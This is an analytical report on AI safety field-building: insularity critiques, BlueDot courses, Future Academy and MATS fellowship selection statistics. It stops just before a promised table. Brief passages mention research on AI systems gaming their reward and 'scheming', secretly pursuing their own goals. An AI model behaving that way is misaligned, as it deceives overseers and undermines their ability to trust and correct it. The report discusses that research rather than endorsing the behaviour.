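# Recruiting outsiders and professionalizing AI safety: whether it made the field less insular

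## The founding network and the charge of insularity

AI safety is a field of research and policy work. On the simplest definition, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider this definition in *What Is AI Safety?* and argue that people in the field often talk about their work in ways that do not fit it. For most of the field's history, its members have mainly had catastrophe in mind, meaning human extinction or machines that permanently escape human control. Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and other present harms mostly belong to a neighboring field, AI ethics, which has its own conferences.

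That narrower focus began with the small number of people who built AI safety. Many of them knew one another, and they brought their concerns with them. Critics have called the field insular, and funders, companies and governments have since tried to open it through courses, fellowships, grants and outside hiring.

### Ideas, staff and money

The worry that machines could come to dominate people is older than the field of AI safety. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that the dominance of the machine would come nearer as machines grew more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level. Some forty years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on the risks of machines far more capable than people. His essays and a long piece of Harry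 Potter fan fiction drew readers to the forum LessWrong. The people around the forum and his writings make up the rationalist community. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a 2025 essay in the AI newsletter Transformer, many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with their decision to join the field.

Effective altruism (EA) started from a different question, how to do the most good, and used evidence and reasoning to answer it. Its early answers included malaria nets and deworming. Some members then extended the reasoning to people who do not yet exist. If the future could hold vastly more people than the present, even a small cut in the risk of extinction might outweigh almost any other good deed. This view is called longtermism, and its supporters ranked AI near the top of their list of risks.

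A few academics carried the idea further. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the thought experiment of an AI that makes paperclips at everyone's expense, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. That year a group of machine learning researchers also published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats it as the step from philosophy to a technical agenda. The 2016 paper set out five problems: how to stop a system from doing damage its goal does not mention, how to stop it from gaming its reward, how to keep it from exploring dangerously, how to prevent it from failing in unfamiliar conditions, and how people can supervise work too large or difficult to check in full. Most academics still kept their distance. The interpretability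 researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that colleagues were as suspicious as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion."

Most of the early staff came from inside the founding network. In 2023 the foundation Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, asked several hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by one of the foundation's grantmakers, reports the answers of 329 of them. Asked for their top four influences, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours (a career-advice organization with roots in EA), 12% named EA conferences and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. The foundation found some of these people through organizations it funded, so the figures probably overstate its grantees' influence. But the grantmaker also had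 the impression that before 2023, many more people came to AI safety through EA than directly.

Funding came through the same network. Federal science agencies showed little interest in the subject, so research groups turned to donors who already worried about it, most of them with strong ties to EA. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried added a large new source, the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed with his exchange later that year. EA-linked donors still dominate the field's philanthropy.

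In this report, the founding network means the people, funders and organizations from EA and the rationalist community that built AI safety before about 2022. An outsider is someone who enters the field from mainstream machine learning, government, industry or advocacy without earlier ties to that network. Field-building is organized work to increase the number and skill of people in a field through courses, fellowships, grants and events.

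### What the critics allege

Insularity is a field's habit of hiring, funding, citing and listening mainly within one circle. Critics say AI safety's founding network behaves this way, and predict that its mistakes will therefore go uncorrected and a handful of shared assumptions will end up setting everyone's priorities. Someone could agree that the network is insular but doubt that it will have these effects. The network's small size doesn't prove it is insular, because when hardly anyone else takes a problem seriously, there is no one else to hire. The charge holds only if capable outsiders are willing to join and the circle still passes them over.

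The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru made the charge of insularity early and bluntly. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022) described EA as an overwhelmingly white and male group whose ideology was steering AI research into a race to build harmful systems, in the name of safety.

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang made the more patient case in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They treated AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and methods for deciding what counts as knowledge, and asked how it sustains itself. A summary from Princeton CITP, the technology policy center where the collaboration began, lists the four activities they studied: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic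 Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, says they observed those settings and found close-knit networks, heavy jargon and a risk of intellectual monoculture. The four activities reinforce one another. A student meets the ideas on a forum or in a campus group, gets career advice from people who hold them, and takes a job producing work that the next student will read.

Ahmed explained the motive in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. She had long noticed a tightly clustered group at Berkeley's AI events, and in 2022 she wondered how Bankman-Fried's money would affect it. Some outsiders came for the funding, such as computer science professors who took grants that bought them out of a semester's teaching and did not look into the ideas behind the money. Ahmed also reported forum posts in which members advised one another not to mention a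 project's EA connection.

The study is good evidence of how insularity works in AI safety but poor evidence of how insular the field is. It looked at the community's own forums and contests, where any researcher would find a community. The team also chose not to examine parallel groups in depth, so the study cannot show whether AI safety is more insular than AI ethics or any other young specialty. In a 2025 talk at UC Santa Cruz, Ahmed described field-building as the project that the overlapping communities had merged to pursue. If that is right, some of the supposed remedies for insularity are also ways the founding network reproduces itself.

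People inside the field have made the complaint too. Between March 2023 and February 2024 Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and published the results as *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). He asked each of them, among other things, whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. Eight called it too insular. (Nine complained of too much abstract argument and too little experiment, the only more common theme.) Their reasons varied:

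- Two thought safety researchers had brushed aside AI ethics, although both camps want testing and independent audits.
- Two wanted more contact with academia, because work that appears only on LessWrong or its stricter offshoot, the Alignment Forum, gets less peer review.
- Two said that people trained in computing and mathematics undervalue other disciplines.
- Two blamed jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, for putting newcomers off.

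Ajeya Cotra said that some groups, including MIRI, had kept too many results secret. Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists preferred the company of like-minded people.

McLean asks readers not to give these findings much weight. He picked people partly for diversity of opinion and partly because he could reach them, no one from MIRI was available, and everybody he approached already took extreme AI risk at least somewhat seriously. This last limitation makes the result more telling, because eight people who did not object to the field's purpose still brought up its insularity in answer to an open question.

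By late 2025 the complaint had shifted toward institutions. Transformer described a parallel system in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the field's own institutions. Its example is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it hired alumni of Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. To join the Alignment Forum, a person must first win the trust of existing members, and a professional job in alignment is not enough. The essay also reports a complaint from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network, is popular because Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers like it. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. These examples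 show that the ties exist, but not how often they change a decision.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) is the newest and most quantitative statement of the charge. It calls AI safety dynamic yet insular and says the field developed mainly outside academia. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of that gap follows from the sorting rules, which gave each paper a single main label and assigned discrimination and privacy to ethics by definition. The growth in safety papers is evidence against the oldest form of the charge, that the field is one circle of friends, because a 6.4% share comes to roughly 1,300 papers in 2025, too many for such a group to have written.

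### Reasons to bring in outsiders

The argument from scrutiny is that people who fear a danger are prone to see signs of it, and that colleagues who share the fear make poor referees. A group of researchers quoted in Transformer applied this to work on "scheming", the possibility that an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. They compared it with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which committed scientists read too much into what their animals did, and argued that a real risk deserves stricter methods. In a first attempt to measure the problem, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a very small pilot with a single reader, though even the upper end of his confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 28%.

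Outsiders can also bring knowledge that safety researchers lack. Gillian Hadfield told McLean that safety researchers often treat human values as a fixed list that common sense can supply, while social scientists think people continually produce norms through how they treat one another. If Hadfield is right, aligning AI with that list starts from a mistake that a sociologist would have caught early.

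Legitimacy is another concern. Peer review and credentials are slow, but they earn scientists public trust, and a field without them has to earn it some other way. This matters more now that governments have set up AI safety institutes (official names vary) to test advanced AI models and study their risks, because the institutes' staff must defend their conclusions to people who never chose the founding network as their advisers. McLean makes a related point about allies in *Big Picture AI Safety*: bird conservationists and people worried about rising seas have different priorities but far more in common with each other than with fossil fuel companies, and AI safety might gain from a similarly broad coalition.

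The simplest argument is about numbers. A person who persuades one equally able friend to spend a career on the problem roughly doubles their own contribution, which *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* calls the multiplier effect. Ryan Kidd directs MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he considers what it would take to make the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. By his figures, the supply of researchers whom MATS puts to work grows by a factor of 1.25 a year, which compounds to about sixfold over eight years. Applications grow by a factor of 1.8 a year, which would compound to about a hundredfold. Applications from would-be mentors grow faster still, by a factor of 2.2 a year, so Kidd concludes that the field is short of training programs and of people to found new organizations.

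### Reasons for caution

Insularity makes hiring faster. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that only strangers need checking. The weeks saved matter to people who expect transformative AI within a few years.

The deeper objections concern how newcomers would change the field. One fear is that people without a prior concern about extinction will drift toward problems that are easier to publish or sell. Another is that people will join for the work without believing in the cause. A participant in a 2023 forum debate warned that someone may switch to AI because they cannot find other work and see where the grants go. Employers try to screen for this by assessing "mission alignment", the degree to which a candidate shares the organization's concern about severe AI risk. Sharing that concern is different from knowing the field's vocabulary,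 which is much easier to acquire.

Critics also worry about standards. An influential 2022 memo argued that building a mass movement would dilute the field's quality. In a 2025 post, Kidd wrote that he did not really understand this concern, since programs can keep their bar high. A commenter replied that they cannot, because rejected applicants learn to imitate whatever the selection process rewards, which makes every signal of talent noisier. The commenter added that by the end of a MATS program, half the participants could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disputed that and pointed out that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings of its fellows rose. The commenter answered that a surge in applications is what one would expect if people were gaming the process, and that ratings would rise if more mentors wanted only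 machine learning skill. Kidd largely agreed about the mentors but considered this an advantage. The two disagreed less about the trend than about whether a good safety researcher must already have a view of the whole problem or can develop one on the job.

The last fear is that recruitment helps companies make models more powerful. That work requires some of the same skills as making models safe, so a safety training program may be supplying companies with people who can do it.

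Kidd (2023) had answered several of these worries in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*. He replied to the objection that there were too few jobs by saying that alumni had started three teams or organizations that were hiring, and that people who returned to academia or industry with better skills still counted as a success. He answered the concern about deference to mentors by explaining that fellows must write a research plan naming the threat they are working on, and may change mentors. He gave the most attention to the danger of helping AI development. He said the median fellow was already a graduate student in a technical subject and would probably have worked in AI regardless. MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, on safety job boards and on the LessWrong and EA forums. It paid less than an industry internship and required knowledge equivalent to an introductory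 safety course. Kidd also estimated that one extra safety researcher was worth five to ten extra researchers on AI capabilities, so the benefit would outweigh the harm even if a few fellows per cohort moved to capabilities work.

As a reply to people who feared reckless growth, this is a reasonable one, although the ratio of five or ten to one is a guess. As a reply to people who complain of insularity it is close to a confession. The safeguards against bad recruits were low pay, prior reading and advertisements placed where the founding network already gathered. Kidd's own account was that fellows generally came from the AI safety and EA communities. That makes it doubtful how many were counterfactual entrants, people who would not have entered the field without the program. The general difficulty is that any filter strict enough to guarantee conviction will tend to select people who acquired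 it in the usual places. (MATS had started to advertise more widely by the summer of 2023, and its organizers expected average applicant quality to dip as a result.)

Some members of the network wanted to separate the field from it instead. An argument that circulated within EA from 2022 held that people need no philosophy of future generations to want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, and that the altruistic framing drives away people with this motive. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Barnes (2023) suggested, while stressing his uncertainty, that AI safety should grow within machine learning and EA should grow in its other causes, until their relationship resembled the one between EA and animal welfare. One reply objected that global health and animal welfare existed long before EA and have their own institutions, whereas AI safety developed within EA. The same person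 still expected AI safety to separate eventually. Others wanted more overlap, for instance so that people who work on animal welfare could challenge the field's preoccupation with human interests. *The soul of EA is in trouble* grants that the EA label makes broad alliances harder, but calls it a mistake for safety workers to disparage EA, because well-informed people will find the connection anyway. Dropping the label would also leave the same donors funding the same organizations.

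### Composition, culture and control

Much of this argument conflates three things that an effort to open a field might change: who works in it (composition), what norms its members follow (culture), and who decides on money and priorities (control).

The easiest evidence to collect is about the field's composition, meaning where people worked before, what they studied and how they first heard of the field. Numbers of applicants or course graduates are weak evidence, since many will never work in AI safety and others would have come anyway. The useful figures are the share of jobs held by outsiders, at both senior and junior levels, and the share of those outsiders who would not have entered the field without recruitment. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, maps who collaborates with whom and finds that people with hybrid credentials connect the academic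 and corporate worlds. Such people are a change from the early days of MIRI, but their presence does not show whose norms they follow.

A change in the field's culture would show in how established members behave, since newcomers who learn to talk like everyone else have not changed it. One measure is homophily, the tendency of people in a network to link to others like themselves, which researchers can observe in who writes papers with whom. If outsiders made up half of all authors and people chose co-authors without regard to background, about half of an insider's co-authors would be outsiders. A much lower figure would mean that the two groups were sharing a field without mixing. Other signs of a less insular culture would be routine replication by unconnected teams and disclosure of funding and personal ties. Professionalization is also mostly a matter of culture. It is the shift from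 volunteers and acquaintances to paid careers, credentials, formal procedures and outside standards of quality, and a field can professionalize a great deal while its formal procedures keep choosing the same sort of person.

Lists of grantmakers, board members and research directors show who has the authority to make decisions. To find out whether outsiders or the founding network actually control those decisions, one needs a case where the two groups wanted different things and a record of who got their way, since control is hard to see when everyone agrees.

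An invented example shows how far apart these can come. The Larkspur Institute, a fictional research nonprofit, spends five years opening itself up:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10 | 40 |
| Outsiders among them | 0 | 30 |
| Board seats held by the founding network | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Income from one EA-linked foundation | 90% | 90% |
| Who approves research topics | Director and foundation | Director and foundation |

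Three-quarters of Larkspur's researchers are now outsiders, and they have changed its habits. Staff submit papers to conferences and have dropped most of the jargon. Then a former air-accident investigator proposes a study of injuries that AI products have already caused. The researchers rank it first among the year's proposals. The director turns it down because the foundation's grant covers only work on deceptive models, and the board sees no reason to ask for different terms. If a second donor had supplied half the budget, and the board had approved the study over the director's objection, control over what Larkspur studies would have shifted with the same forty researchers in place.

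## Introductory courses open to newcomers

For someone who knows nobody in AI safety, the easiest way in is a free introductory course. The best-known provider is BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches small groups online. Most participants start with its AGI Strategy course. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.)

BlueDot began inside the founding network. In the summer of 2021 Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local EA group, ran an online seminar on AGI safety for 168 people. Dewi Erwan, the group's previous executive director according to Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022), co-founded BlueDot in 2022. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the organization grew from reading groups at Cambridge to a first course with 400 participants in 2022, and had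 trained more than 10,000 people by late 2026. It has raised $71 million, employs 20 people and plans to employ 50 within a year. Good Ventures, an EA-linked foundation, supplied a large part of the money. It lists a three-year grant of $25.6 million that Coefficient Giving recommended.

BlueDot's founders and this funder were already part of the circle, but the courses could still change who works in the field if the people who take them come from outside that circle.

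### Who hears of the course, and who gets in

The most detailed public figures are for BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) sorted participants by how they had heard of the course. About 60% of accepted participants had come on someone's recommendation. The EA community accounted for 20% of accepted participants, 80,000 Hours for another 15%, and search engines for 8%. These figures don't show how many participants belonged to EA, because many people read 80,000 Hours without joining anything, and the 20% who cited an unspecified recommendation may include friends of EA members.

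Staff ignored these sources when scoring applications but still accepted 63% of applicants from LessWrong, 58% from 80,000 Hours and only 14% from LinkedIn adverts. Jones suspected that the first two groups were more likely to share BlueDot's framing of the problem and to have thought about how they could help. The preference had some justification, since 30% of the LessWrong participants submitted a project that staff rated as high-quality and nobody who came through the adverts did. But very few participants had come through the adverts, and BlueDot set the standard for both applications and projects. Its advertising was also poor at the time. Early figures for the next round suggested that its LinkedIn spending had become at least ten times as cost-effective.

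BlueDot applicants who say they came from LinkedIn can mean different things. *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?* (Jones, 2024) reports that BlueDot wrote to 125 recent applicants who had given that answer without further detail. Of the 51 who replied, 26 had seen a post by someone other than BlueDot, and 15 had seen an advert or a post from BlueDot's own accounts. The survey did not ask who wrote the other posts, so an applicant from LinkedIn could be a stranger to the field or a friend of a past graduate. No current figures on participants' backgrounds or earlier ties to EA are public.

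Admission has become harder as the courses have grown. The 2022 alignment course received 450 applications and made 342 offers. By April 2026, BlueDot was rejecting more than half of the applicants to AGI Strategy, according to Ang's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* (2026). An impressive CV is not enough, and Ang mentions rejecting people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications. BlueDot wants people who are already applying for roles, going to events, building things, writing, or talking to people in the field. Ang also asks applicants to consider whether they care about frontier AI or AI in general, why they want the course now, and whether they will act on it within six months.

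This helps a nurse or a civil servant without an elite degree, but it is less helpful to someone who has only just heard of the subject, because people go to the right events and talk to the right people only after they have found the field. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is explicitly for people new to working on AI safety, and it is written for someone who has already read some essays and watched the talks.

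How well do the selectors choose? In 2024 they relied mostly on three open questions. Facilitators, the people who lead the discussion groups, later singled out 11% of the participants whom staff had rated "strong yes" and 5% of the others. On other measures the rating predicted nothing: 14% of the "strong yes" group and 12% of the rest produced high-quality projects, and the two groups attended about equally well. Jones also looked up a few rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot should probably have taken them. Among the strong participants whom staff had nearly missed, the main weakness was a vague account of how they would have an impact. That is a weakness one would expect in an outsider, who does not yet know what jobs exist. (BlueDot has since changed its application form.)

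### From discussion group to job

The AGI Strategy course takes 25 hours, spread over five days or five weeks. In each of its five units, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call with a facilitator. They need time, a decent internet connection and enough confidence to debate people they don't know. In 2024 BlueDot asked facilitators to name the most promising members of their groups, so facilitators evaluated participants whom admissions staff had already assessed.

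People who can code may go on to a 30-hour project course with weekly mentoring. The 2024 alignment course ended with a project, which staff graded. The top grade required new, clearly written work that was directly relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to others. BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1* describes another route for would-be founders. Staff interview the participants who write the best problem statements and invite some to a week of intensive work on starting an organization. They look for people who are "both capable and mission-aligned", so a skilled newcomer who remains unconvinced of the mission has little chance of being invited.

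Employers and selective research fellowships make their own decisions about BlueDot Impact's graduates, but BlueDot now provides some of the money that many graduates need before anyone will hire them. Its *Career Transition Grants* pay between $20,000 and $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity full time, and 84 people had received one by late 2026. Applicants must show recent action and explain how their work could reduce catastrophic risks. BlueDot staff review the evidence, sometimes contact a reference or an outside expert, and interview the most promising applicants. Recipients may also get introductions to people in the field.

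BlueDot Impact has also made about 1,360 smaller *Rapid Grants*, averaging roughly $3,000. Neither these nor the larger grants require a BlueDot course, but BlueDot tells Rapid Grant applicants that they are more likely to succeed if they are course participants, alumni, facilitators or active members of the AI safety or biosecurity community. BlueDot can therefore judge the same newcomer at course admission, on their project, at the incubator and when they need more money.

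### What 37% and 6% measure

In 2024 BlueDot traced the people it had accepted for the 2022 alignment course. Staff searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent alumni a survey. They then compared the results with the plans each person had described when applying.

| Group | People | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted for the course | 342 | 100% |
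| Working on AI safety at the start | 18 | 5% |
| Working on it about full time in 2024 | 123 | 36% |
| Net increase | 105 | 31% |
| Of these, already wanted such a career | 85 | 25% |
| Of these, had no such plan | 20 | 6% |

BlueDot rounds the 36% up to 37% and presents it as the headline result. The figure shows where participants ended up, which is useful to an employer deciding where to advertise. It is nearly worthless as a measure of the course's effect, because a course that admitted only people with signed job offers would score close to 100%.

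The 6% is BlueDot's estimate of counterfactual entrants, people who would not be working in AI safety without the course. It is based on the 20 people who had expressed no interest in an AI safety career. From their plans and survey answers, BlueDot judged that most of them would otherwise be doing something else. The true figure could be lower because ChatGPT, which appeared between the course and the survey, drew many people's attention to AI independently of the course. It could also be higher because some of the 85 who already wanted AI safety jobs might have given up without the course. BlueDot credits the course only with helping those 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

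The count of 123 people in AI safety jobs does not show how many entered the field because of the course. A comparison with similar people who did not take it would give a better estimate. Suppose BlueDot had followed applicants it only just rejected and found that 10% were working on AI safety two years later. At that rate, 32 of the 324 participants who started outside the field would have entered it anyway, and the course could be credited with about 73 of the 105 who did. If the rate were 30%, 97 would have entered anyway and the course could be credited with 8. Both rates are invented, and even this method would overstate the course's effect somewhat if the selectors had picked the better candidates.

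At £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000. That is £1,200 for each participant working in the field in 2024, or £7,500 for each of the 20. Even £7,500 is low if the entrants are capable.

None of this shows whether the course made the field less insular, because people who entered the field because of the course were not necessarily outsiders. An EA organizer, for example, might have switched to AI from a planned career in animal welfare. A software engineer with no friends in EA would be an outsider, but if they already wanted to work on AI safety, the course would not be the reason they entered the field.

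The evidence has not improved much since. BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. If that rate applied to all 10,000 people it has trained, 2,500 of them would have landed such roles. On BlueDot Impact's blog in October 2026, Erwan estimated that the whole field has two to three thousand full-time workers. Either the rate applies to a smaller group or "impactful roles" include much more than full-time AI safety work. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 review of 17 programs, found that none had used its rejected applicants as a comparison group, although all score applicants and keep their contact details. Only two published the response rate for the survey behind their results.

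### A program that turned insiders away

Future Academy, a small program that ran from October 2022 to April 2023, did survey its rejected applicants, and it also took the opposite approach to recruitment. According to Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, the organizers wanted people who were new to EA and rejected dozens of applicants for being too involved in it already. The program offered students and young professionals four weekend retreats, coaching and a project with a mentor, and its syllabus covered AI as one of several global threats. Of the people admitted, 88% had spent under 100 hours on EA and had never been to a meet-up, and 56% were women. At least three of them came through advertising, which had a budget of $2,000. The organizers were therefore able to find outsiders, at least for a program of 25 places.

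The comparison group was the 30 best rejected applicants who were not already deeply involved in EA. Fourteen answered the survey, which offered a $20 gift card. The program's own staff rated everyone's expected contribution. The highest score they gave was 10, typically for someone entering a junior job in a priority field. Five of the 21 fellows who finished had a 10 at the end, including one who had started with it, as did two of the 14 rejected applicants. At the rejected applicants' rate, three of the 21 fellows would have had a 10, so the difference is about two people.

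The difference in contacts was much clearer. Fellows gained an average of 14 people they could ask for guidance or a favor, compared with 3 for the rejected applicants. They also felt much more connected to people working on the long-term future. They became only slightly more convinced that such a career fitted their values.

The rating scale also shows what the organizers hoped newcomers would become. One fellow arrived wanting to manage ecosystem restoration and left looking for a job at a startup working on an existential risk, and staff gave him a 10. Another, from East Africa, had never heard of EA and left planning an organization to train local researchers. The organizers gave him a 2, although they were confident he would do something impressive. Future Academy brought in new people but rated them by how far they adopted the network's priorities, and some fellows felt pressure to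 do so. Three complained about an organizer, for instance for being too pushy with EA ideas, and said it made them less inclined to engage with the movement. Impact Academy took advice and kept the organizer on.

### What participants take with them

BlueDot's courses are larger and much less intimate, but they too pass on more than knowledge, because established members of the field had a large say in the reading list. When BlueDot redesigned its courses in 2025, it interviewed more than 50 experts from across the AI safety community, according to BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* (2025).

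The outline of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* singles out the risks of loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. This is broader than the early network's fixation on runaway machines, and one part of the course examines objections to the strategies it teaches. The outline does not include biased hiring software or fairness metrics, and Ang directs people who care mainly about those to other courses. Any course has to leave something out, but newcomers who meet the field this way learn early on that discrimination is a subject for other fields.

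Contacts may be the most valuable thing newcomers gain. Anyone can read the course materials online for free, so Ang tells applicants that they are really applying for access to a community of more than 8,000 people. BlueDot also promises that participants will meet "people in the field who can open doors for you". This is a real gain for someone without such contacts, and it is hard to see how a reading list could provide it. BlueDot's staff are aware that it also brings a danger of elitism and echo chambers, and in Into AI Safety's *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), Ang discussed how the organization tries to counter both.

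Newcomers can take an introductory course through a university or local group without going through BlueDot's admissions. BlueDot Impact lets anyone teach its curriculum without permission, and in 2026 a volunteer with a non-technical background taught it in two week-long reading groups on Zoom. AI Safety Collab supports local groups in running an eight-week course, using BlueDot's material for the governance track, and reports that 63% of participants in earlier rounds finished. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members found AI safety roles in a year. They advise other groups to identify promising people during the introductory course and invest heavily in them.

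These independent groups can admit anyone, including people BlueDot has rejected. They cannot offer BlueDot's certificate, career support or a place in its online community, so members who want those must each apply to BlueDot in the usual way. BlueDot also asks the groups' organizers to tell it about any standout participants.

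## How research fellowships choose their fellows

A research fellowship pays someone to do AI safety research full time for a few months under an established researcher. At MATS, the best-known program, the winter 2027 fellowship lasts 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month, covers their housing, meals and travel, and gives them an office, a research manager and up to $16,000 a month for computing. Mentors come from organizations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply get one.

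The contacts a newcomer makes through a fellowship may matter more than the money. A course can teach someone the arguments, but employers want to see a piece of research and hear from a person who watched them do it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, calls fellowships the default way for researchers to enter the field and says they help people prove to employers that they share the mission. Because fellowships select for research skill, people who would be good at operations or management often have to rely on personal connections instead.

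The same author expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish fellowships in 2026. That is close to Erwan's estimate of the field's full-time workforce, so the field would roughly double in a year if every fellow were new to it and found a job in it. Some fellows are not new, such as a researcher listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* who has a doctorate in alignment and had already completed two other safety fellowships, one of them MATS.

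As applications multiplied, MATS's acceptance rate fell from a third to 4.3% by summer 2025, or to about 7% if only people who completed every stage are counted. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many other fellowships accept fewer than 3%, and many take fewer people than they have room for.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

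Most of the public evidence on how MATS chooses fellows comes from MATS (2026), a May 2026 set of 31 short analyses of its selection rounds. The page names no author and is not on MATS's website. Whoever wrote it had the application records and was drafting advice for the next round, which suggests an insider. Outsiders cannot check the figures against the records.

MATS originally left each stream, meaning one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, to review its own applicants. It then added some central review, and relied on it more heavily in summer 2026. The counts below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

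| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Drew interest from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made a stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation, chose research tracks and ranked a list of AI risks. A language model then screened out the roughly one in ten applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

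The second stage removed far more. Language models marked each application against a rubric, and MATS combined the marks into a single score. For empirical research, the largest track, the formula was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

The technical execution mark was half machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research skills mark by 1 if the applicant's experience bore directly on the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. If two applicants earn the same mark, m, on everything, the one with direct experience scores m overall, and the one with distant experience scores 0.30m + 0.35m + 0.15m, or 0.80m. A good physicist would therefore score a fifth less than an equally good researcher who has worked on the streams' topics. The multiplier penalizes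 distance from the subject, so a mainstream machine learning researcher who knew nobody in the founding network could avoid the penalty.

At the third stage, candidates applied to individual streams, which set work tests, held interviews and ranked those they wanted. The 126 offers came from these rankings, and the other 63 people ranked went onto a waiting list. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes spending 22 hours on the previous round, including 13 on applications to individual streams, and reaching a work test. A student can find that much time more easily than someone with a job and children.

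Mentors make the final decision on fellows, so it matters who picks the mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS and requested a total of 223 fellows, for a cohort of about 80. MATS chose among the applicants by consulting experts with a range of perspectives within the AI existential safety field. A newcomer can therefore get in without ties to the founding network, but people who share the field's main concern have already screened the research on offer.

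MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 applicants without the necessary score reached the third stage because of their coding test results, and streams ranked five of them. Another 14 had trained with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who runs his own selection process. All 14 had failed the second stage, yet eight of them made a ranked list. None of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed that stage did. Nanda had seen his trainees do research, which is better evidence than a form, so their advantage was not necessarily favoritism. Outsiders are at a disadvantage because they have had no chance to supply such evidence.

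### What a familiar referee is worth

Applicants could name up to two referees, and an AI model sorted the referees by type of employer. Streams ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organization and 7.2% of everyone else, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*

These percentages come from small numbers. Of the 2,203 applicants, 250 (11%) had a safety referee, and streams ranked 49 of those 250 (19.6%). They ranked 140 of the 1,953 applicants without one (7.2%). If applicants with a safety referee had done only as well as the average applicant, streams would have ranked about 21 of them. Still, 74% of the 189 ranked applicants had no safety referee, so having one is an advantage but not a requirement.

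The raw comparison exaggerates the advantage of having a safety referee. Because MATS collected references at the second stage, many applicants who left early never supplied any, and streams ranked only 3 of the 412 applicants with no referee on record. Excluding those 412 raises the share of applicants without a safety referee who were ranked from 7.2% to 8.9%. This narrows the gap a little, but applicants with a safety referee were still more than twice as likely to be ranked.

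The table shows these results alongside mentors' ratings of fellows in the previous cohort, from MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* The last column shows how much higher or lower mentors rated fellows with that type of referee, on a scale of roughly 1 to 10.

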